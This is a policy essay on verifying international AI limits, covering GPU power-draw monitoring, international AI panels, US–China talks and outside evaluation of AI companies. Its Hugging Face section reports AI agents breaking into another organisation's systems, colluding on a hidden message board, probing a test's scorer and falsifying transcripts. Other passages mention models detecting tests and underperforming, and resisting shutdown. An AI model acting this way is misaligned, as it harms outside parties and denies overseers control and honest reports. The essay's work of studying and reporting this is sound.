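Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught software to recognize only permitted work on one H200 GPU, so that it would flag anything else. In a day of recordings, it detected all 188 hidden periods of training, typically within three seconds, but it also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is too little data to estimate a rate, but if the same rate held across 29,000 chips, they would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to decide which ones to investigate, much as seismologists in 1959 had to choose between missing nuclear tests and suspecting that earthquakes were tests.

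Kimpson's method also needs a complete and accurate recording of the permitted work. When part of the recording was missing, the alarm was on almost constantly during some permitted work, so a verifier would notice the problem. A corrupted recording was more dangerous because the detector could then miss training that was taking place, without any sign of a problem. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector.

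Recognising that a chip is training a model is easier than measuring how much computation it has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work a power meter alone could rule out. Some operations take more energy than others, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same meter reading. On Nvidia A100 chips, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity, and the theoretical worst case was 116%. With much more access, including repeat runs of the declared work, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

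The 29,000 chips in the example could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at full speed. Hidden work at 41% of that would come to about 10²⁶ operations, as much as the entire forbidden run, while 5.9% would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵. This rough calculation assumes that the A100 results apply to a large cluster of newer chips and that all the hidden operations are useful for training. Even so, Baker helped to produce a strong argument against relying on power meters alone.

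The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology, and large AI projects employ many people who might talk. The success of these layers depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie. Intelligence findings are also hard for outsiders to check.

The scheme is much stronger if its six layers fail independently. If each had, for illustration, an even chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would miss it one time in 64. But a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview and protect its secrets from spies. If these last three layers always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to one in 16. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the first three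 layers until much more research is done. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend heavily on the last three, which rely on people.

### Capabilities and use

A limit on capabilities would most directly address what worries governments, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. Companies already test their models for such abilities, but a rival state would need proof that the tests were run on the model actually in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only programs both sides have approved. Current chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined state. Even if a test is authentic and finds no dangerous capability, a different test or more skilful use of the model might reveal one.

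*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check which model a company is running. The verifier repeats some requests on the declared model, with the same random choices, and compares the answers. The method allows for small numerical differences between machines, which can change the answers even when the company is running the declared model. In experiments it detected even subtle departures from the declared settings, but the tests left out some techniques that companies use to answer faster.

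This would show which model produced an answer, but not what the user wanted it for. Avellar and Grunewald think that checking a customer's declared purpose against its known business is relatively ineffective. They think audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies give each customer would work somewhat better. But an auditor who knows that a customer rented 5,000 chips still does not know whether the customer used them to design medicines or weapons.

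### Copies, open weights and later computation

A limit on training compute does not restrict models that already exist. Copying a model's weights takes a tiny fraction of the computation that produced them, so a state that obtains a copy gains the capability without a training run that others could detect. Nuclear technology has no close parallel, because plutonium cannot be copied. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and no later agreement can recall the copies.

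Computation used after the first training run also weakens a limit on that run. Developers improve finished models with further training, and many models solve harder problems when they can use more computation on each answer. The limit may cover neither. Scher's 2025 proposal therefore has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for later training. Limiting the computation models use to answer questions would be much harder, because companies use it to serve their customers.

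A register of chips would still help after a model is published, because the model needs hardware to run and whoever controls the chips can limit how many copies run at once. That limit matters if the danger comes from millions of copies working together, but it offers little protection if a single copy can do serious harm.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Fujimoto and Benz think arms control is not ready for AI because AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on. For example, nobody can show in advance whether a military AI system will make a crisis worse. They cite simulations in which language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated suddenly and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but have not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz mainly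 use nuclear arms control as their model, but they see similar obstacles to verification in the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, partly because software is intangible and changes quickly.

Baker's view conflicts with this less than it first appears to, because he wants to verify the number and activity of chips, while Fujimoto and Benz are mainly concerned with how models behave. They also describe compute as measurable and suggest monitoring it in military systems, where they expect it to predict danger better than it does for AI in general. They present this as a hypothesis for research, but it seems doubtful for weapons such as drones, which can be dangerous with fairly small models.

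Baker is probably right that verifiers could count most chips and, with enough access, learn a good deal about what the chips are doing. But verifiers cannot tell how dangerous a model is from a verified count of the operations used to train it, and efficiency gains keep changing the relationship between the two. The seismologists also argued about how to convert their measurements into yields, but the destructive power of a kiloton stayed the same.

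Hatz's review covers 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They deal with the early control of new technologies, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, usually with reservations. They point out that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies play a much larger part, and that governments disagree about the danger.

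Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. She says the comparison provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. This is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but a negotiator can't use the comparison to determine whether a particular sensor will work. Her selection also favours authors who find the comparison helpful, since she included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history.

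### What inspectors could do now

Physical inspection is the most mature way to check known data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes it as deployable today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of auditing, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

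Inspectors could count chips and install cameras instead of waiting for chips that can securely report their own location. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a large training run normally exchange enormous amounts of data, while a group of chips answering questions needs far less communication with other groups. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and only a slow one to other groups. It could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. The restriction would become less effective as methods of training across slow connections improved.

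Inspections can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China and deceiving inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them around. They would also give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors, because the agency that enforces American export controls has few staff and outdated technology.

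A rival state's inspectors would also work close to valuable model weights and other secrets. Governments would probably accept chip counts and cable checks first, because these reveal less than examining programs. If the inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have the owner switch them off and let the inspectors check that they stayed off. This needs no new technology, but an owner who has spent billions of dollars on a data centre would have strong reasons to resist it.

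## International panels and unofficial dialogues on AI

Governments that want to negotiate limits on chips or training runs first need to agree roughly on what AI systems can do and which dangers are real. Two international groups of scientists now summarise the evidence for them. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Chinese and Western researchers also meet privately, as Soviet and American scientists did through Pugwash. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments opened their own talks.

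### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed to support a review of the science led by Bengio. He recruited a team of writers, mostly academics, who published an interim version in May 2024 and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025.

Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* lists the panel's members as nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The nominees advise the chair, but the writers decide what goes in the report. Under the project's rules, the writers should record where experts disagree and why.

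More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. They found that models had become better at recognising when they were being tested, which makes the test results harder to trust.

The writers do not recommend policies. They may explain how well a safeguard works, for example, but they do not say whether a government should require it. This keeps them close to Pielke's honest broker, although choosing which dangers get a chapter is itself a judgement about what governments should worry about.

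Despite the rule, the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not back the second, Bengio confirmed. The Trump administration's general hostility to international AI governance is a likelier reason than anything in the text, since a White House official told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all international efforts at central control of AI.

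### Forty members and two votes against

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies.

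On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Ukraine and Tunisia abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nonetheless includes two Americans and two Chinese scientists. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs.

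The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, timed for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Assembly had designed the dialogue to end in a summary by its two chairs rather than a negotiated text, so the panel's findings could inform governments there but not bind them. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the dialogue moves to New York in May of that year.

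### What the UN panel found

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time that evidence exists. The International AI Safety Report, written by a different team under Yoshua Bengio, had used the same term in January 2025.

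The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the doubling time is d months and the next assessment comes T months later, the tasks have grown in the meantime by a factor of

G = 2^(T/d)

In the ten months between July 2026 and May 2027, the trend implies growth by a factor of between 2.7 and 5.7. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce an assessment. Over six years, even the slower rate would give a factor of about 1,250. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but the possibility of such rapid growth explains why the AI panel reports every year and can publish shorter briefs in between.

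The panel also doubts the evidence, so more frequent reports solve only part of the problem. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and others may detect a test and perform below their true ability. The panel still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggests private test sets, monitoring after release and deeper access for independent evaluators.

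The members write that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also doubts the common remedy of having a person approve the result at the end of the process. It thinks people should concentrate on tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or results that no machine can check, and it notes that nobody has turned "human oversight" into a measurable requirement.

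Unlike arms controllers, the panel uses "verification" to mean assessing whether an AI system works as intended, which it calls an open challenge. In its security findings, the panel says only that international coordination could reduce global risks. It does not discuss counting chips, metering power or inspecting data centres there, or which limits on AI rival countries could check.

The 2025 resolution also restricts the panel to non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear command. The panel's remit does cover cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure, and the risk that private groups might use AI to make biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe would expect this line between civilian and military AI to be hard to maintain.

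The panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", but it does not follow this strictly. It writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and it calls a UN platform a promising place for talks between governments, companies and scientists. The co-chairs go further when they speak for themselves. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Ressa says the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

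### Legitimacy and independence

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says every such panel has to strike a balance, because governments tend to ignore scientists who work in complete isolation from them, but scientists lose credibility if they let governments edit their findings.

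The climate panel deals with this by giving governments and scientists separate tasks. Governments help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary, while scientists assess the evidence and write the chapters. A government that has approved a summary finds it harder to dispute later. The process causes delays, and Oweke notes that approval has become more difficult as climate politics has grown more bitter.

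Governments disagreed about how much of this to copy for AI. Developing countries wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any way for governments to guide it. They largely won, and the Assembly passed a vague resolution without settling the panel's working rules.

This was probably the right choice for an annual report. Line-by-line approval by 193 governments could easily take longer than the year it covers, and the negotiations over a scientific board for the Biological Weapons Convention show how one government can delay a text. The drawback is that governments are not committed to the findings. The United States, for example, voted against appointing the panel's members and has never had to accept anything they wrote.

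Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies and of the UN itself, though neither separation is complete. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The UN office for digital technologies, the telecommunication union and UNESCO reviewed the candidates and now help to run the secretariat. António Guterres told members that conflict-of-interest safeguards would protect their independence, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

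A critic argues in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel faults companies for assessing themselves but relies on evidence from those companies or groups close to them. This is partly fair. The panel's longest example of a dangerous capability concerns Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and much of what outsiders knew about its ability to find software flaws came from Anthropic and its partners. But several of the trends in the report come from METR and Epoch AI, which are research groups, not developers. The panel's job is to summarise existing research, and it cannot demand a model for testing. It reports that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, so without company evidence it would have little to say about the newest ones.

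### The panel on nuclear war

The General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel in December 2024 to study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades afterward. The UN had last studied the subject in the 1980s. The Secretary-General appointed 21 members in 2025, and they are due to report in 2027.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | UN nuclear war panel |
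|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly, 2025 | General Assembly, 2024 |
| Who chooses the scientists | The chair | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | Secretary-General |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks, non-military | Effects of nuclear war |
| Duration | New editions since 2024 | Standing, yearly reports | One study |

France, Russia and Britain voted against the nuclear study, and the United States abstained. Britain explained its vote by saying that everyone already knew nuclear war would be devastating. That is true in general, but climate scientists disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and therefore about how many people far from the war would starve. The study's findings could also embarrass states that rely on the threat of nuclear war for their security.

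The nuclear panel has an easier scientific task than the AI panel. Its members can work from physics, weather models and records of past fires, and a warhead's yield will not change during their study. Its subject is openly military, which the AI panel's may not be. The two votes suggest that scientists can face political opposition even on a narrow, slow-moving question if powerful states dislike the likely answer.

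### Chinese and Western scientists in private

The best-known unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four computer scientists convened the first in England in October 2023: Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Unlike most Pugwash conferences, these meetings aim to produce a short public statement that participants sign.

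| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Plans for emergencies, and research on how states could verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers, and red lines that others can verify |

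The Beijing red lines concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their makers about any of this. Senior scientists from both countries agreed on the list, which their governments had not done. But the red lines all concern what a system can do or does, so the UN panel's doubts about testing apply to all of them. The later statements emphasize verification, which suggests that the participants saw this too.

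Other meetings have included people closer to power. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a Tsinghua institute have run a dialogue on AI and national security that includes former officials and officers. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The American and Chinese governments knew of the talks, which the *Financial Times* revealed in January 2024.

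It is hard to find a government decision that these meetings caused. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a subject that participants in the unofficial dialogues had discussed. But the United States, Britain and France had publicly made that commitment in 2022, and American officials had been pressing China to join them. In May 2024, two months after the Beijing statement, 16 companies, including one Chinese firm, promised to define risks they would not accept. Anthropic had published such a policy in September 2023, before the first dialogue met.

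The wording of official statements is no better evidence. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The scientists in Shanghai had asked for much the same in 2025, but the Chinese government had already used the phrase in its AI initiative in October 2023.

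Evangelista could use Soviet-era archives to see who had spoken to whom before a decision. No similar archives are open for Beijing or Washington, so the dialogues may have had more influence than anyone can yet show. Bengio's overlapping roles also make influence harder to trace. When an idea appears in a dialogue's statement and later in a UN report, it may have passed between governments, or the same person may have contributed it to both.

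### The official US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not repeat it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session took place in the United States that September, during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

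Days later the two presidents met in Washington, announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, and said the dialogue would meet again by November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China kept the term AI.

An incident channel had become more urgent that summer, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of other organisations. If such an agent entered a Chinese power company's network by accident, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack. A call from Washington would help only if the Americans already knew what had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, therefore thinks both governments must first require their companies to report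 serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, discusses what the November session between the US and China could settle: how to define a major risk, which incidents to report and how fast, and what should happen if a government fails to report them. Chinese negotiators had reportedly left these details for November because time was short. The writer also talked to a leading participant in unofficial US–Chinese dialogues, which shows some interest in what such participants know, but not that negotiators used their knowledge.

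By mid-November two basic questions were still open: what would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* raised both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

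Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both sides mean the same thing by this, it goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The agreement is also almost impossible to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's suggestion or approved it in two seconds, and neither government has offered to let the other check.

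The governments set the next session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and were preparing it through their trade consultations. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

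By the last week of November, the results were a promised alert channel, a declaration about military decisions and a plan to compare testing methods, none of which limits what either country may build.

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China, are both economic officials, and the published accounts of the preparations name no scientists. In 1958, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union sent scientists to Geneva before they sent diplomats. The alert channel may not need researchers from the start, since officials can agree on telephone numbers and deadlines, but Triolo expects it to need technical staff, perhaps from the two countries' existing AI safety institutes. An exchange on how to test models would need people who have tested frontier models themselves, many of whom work for the companies that make them.

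## Advising governments when companies own the technology

After 1946 American scientists needed a security clearance to advise on the atomic bomb, because the state owned nearly everything connected with it. Scientists now need a company's consent to advise on frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, because OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other firms hold the models, the records of how they behave and the results of most tests. These firms also control many of the most advanced chips and employ many of the specialists. Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) that much safety testing still took place inside the companies, although they were calling for independent assessments.

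While a company is training a model, only its own staff can see how the model's behaviour changes. The company may then use the model internally for months. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company before release. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone. Apollo tests models and wanted deeper access for itself, but an incident in July 2026 supports its argument.

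Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that someone had broken into its systems. It reconstructed more than 17,000 actions from its records and concluded that autonomous AI agents were responsible. It did not know which model they ran on until OpenAI announced that the agents were its own (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A government adviser would have known no more than Hugging Face did.

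### Who can examine a model

Britain and the United States each have a national institute that tests frontier models by agreement with the companies. In November 2024 the institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

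The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Its staff first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a success for voluntary cooperation. It was a success, but both sides wanted to find the flaws. A test that might delay a profitable release would strain the arrangement more.

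METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR also checks companies' safety arguments. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report, along with a version updated in anticipation of changes to that section.

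The European Union relies on legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough or it is investigating a serious risk, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask for source code. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a danger, which may prompt an investigation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

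| Examiner | Who sets the scope | Who grants access | Who may publish | If a firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The institute and the firm, by agreement | The firm | The institute, within the agreement | No penalty; the institute can still test public products |
| US CAISI | The centre and the firm, by agreement | The firm | The centre, within the agreement | No penalty; the centre can still test public products |
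| METR | METR proposes, the firm has to agree | The firm | METR, after the firm's redactions | No penalty, but METR can criticise the firm publicly |
| EU AI Office | The office, within the AI Act | The firm, under a legal duty | The Commission, without trade secrets | A fine |
| Auditors in Illinois | State law | The firm, under a legal duty | Untested until audits begin in 2028 | The firm breaks state law |

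The EU's powers apply to models that companies put on the European market. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so those powers might not have covered it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack. The same day METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, which would otherwise have cost them about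 $400,000.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed earlier, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators also had to leave aside whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour, both of which a government would want to know.

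OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board set up by the agents, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

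To find out what was missing, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their transcripts. They judged that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample of that size cannot show much more, because if missing agents had written 3% of all the messages, it would still contain none of theirs about one time in 20.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Many agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. This drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

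OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators later concluded that the agents instead seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

They had less success with questions that required experiments. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model, so they could not test how it behaved in other circumstances. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. Agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

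They also had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it was lying to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had been.

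OpenAI had considerable control over what the authors published. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the authors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the authors made changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. They also admit that they considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

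*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where some readers objected strongly. One wrote that nobody should call a report independent if the company could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators back. This is a fair description of the terms, but the investigators analysed the evidence themselves and got more of it by complaining. The American Physical Society's panel on beam weapons had also accepted a government review of its text in 1987, but the society had chosen the panel's question.

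OpenAI drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues for its own report, which they did not see before it came out. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was perhaps the most damaging finding about the company's conduct, and it concerned a subject that the outside investigators had agreed not to investigate.

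### Promises from the companies

Scientists inside the companies also give advice in public. In July 2026 employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anyone could read it, unlike the petition that Szilard and other Manhattan Project scientists signed in 1945, which General Groves held back. A government can learn from such a letter that people close to the technology are worried, but the letter gives it no records to check.

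On 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" too, and his company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

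On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not specify how they should work, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters. The chemical industry also helped write the rules for its own inspections, but those rules became part of a treaty that governments had to carry out.

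The companies had commercial reasons to like the idea of outside evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they presented evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down.

They soon had to negotiate the details. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story based partly on unnamed sources, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to competitors, and the parties discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter calling for full independence,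 broad access and protection from company retaliation.

### What the companies had delivered by December 2026

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can remove material in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the content.

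OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data or privileged legal material, and normally no model architecture |
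| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs permission to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Four months; restricted use of what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A single training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal models |
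| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, but had not settled every detail when it announced the partnership.

OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

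In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of organisations but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement and explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers could at least see where evidence was missing.

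METR's two assignments show how much an evaluator's findings depend on its contract. At Anthropic, its team can report on the company's practices. At OpenAI, it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. A government that receives both reports should not take fewer findings about OpenAI as a sign of better conduct.

### Employees, evaluators and state testers

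Company scientists know the technology best. They know which records exist, which tests failed and which colleague to ask. Wijk and colleagues, for example, needed an OpenAI researcher's help to examine data they did not have. But company scientists may own shares that an unfavorable report would make less valuable, and they can lose their jobs.

OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the outside investigators' technical contact. As thezvi understands it, the official reason was that the three had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the firings were justified, but either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. All three say that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise. They know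 the company from the inside, but they are not neutral, having just lost their jobs.

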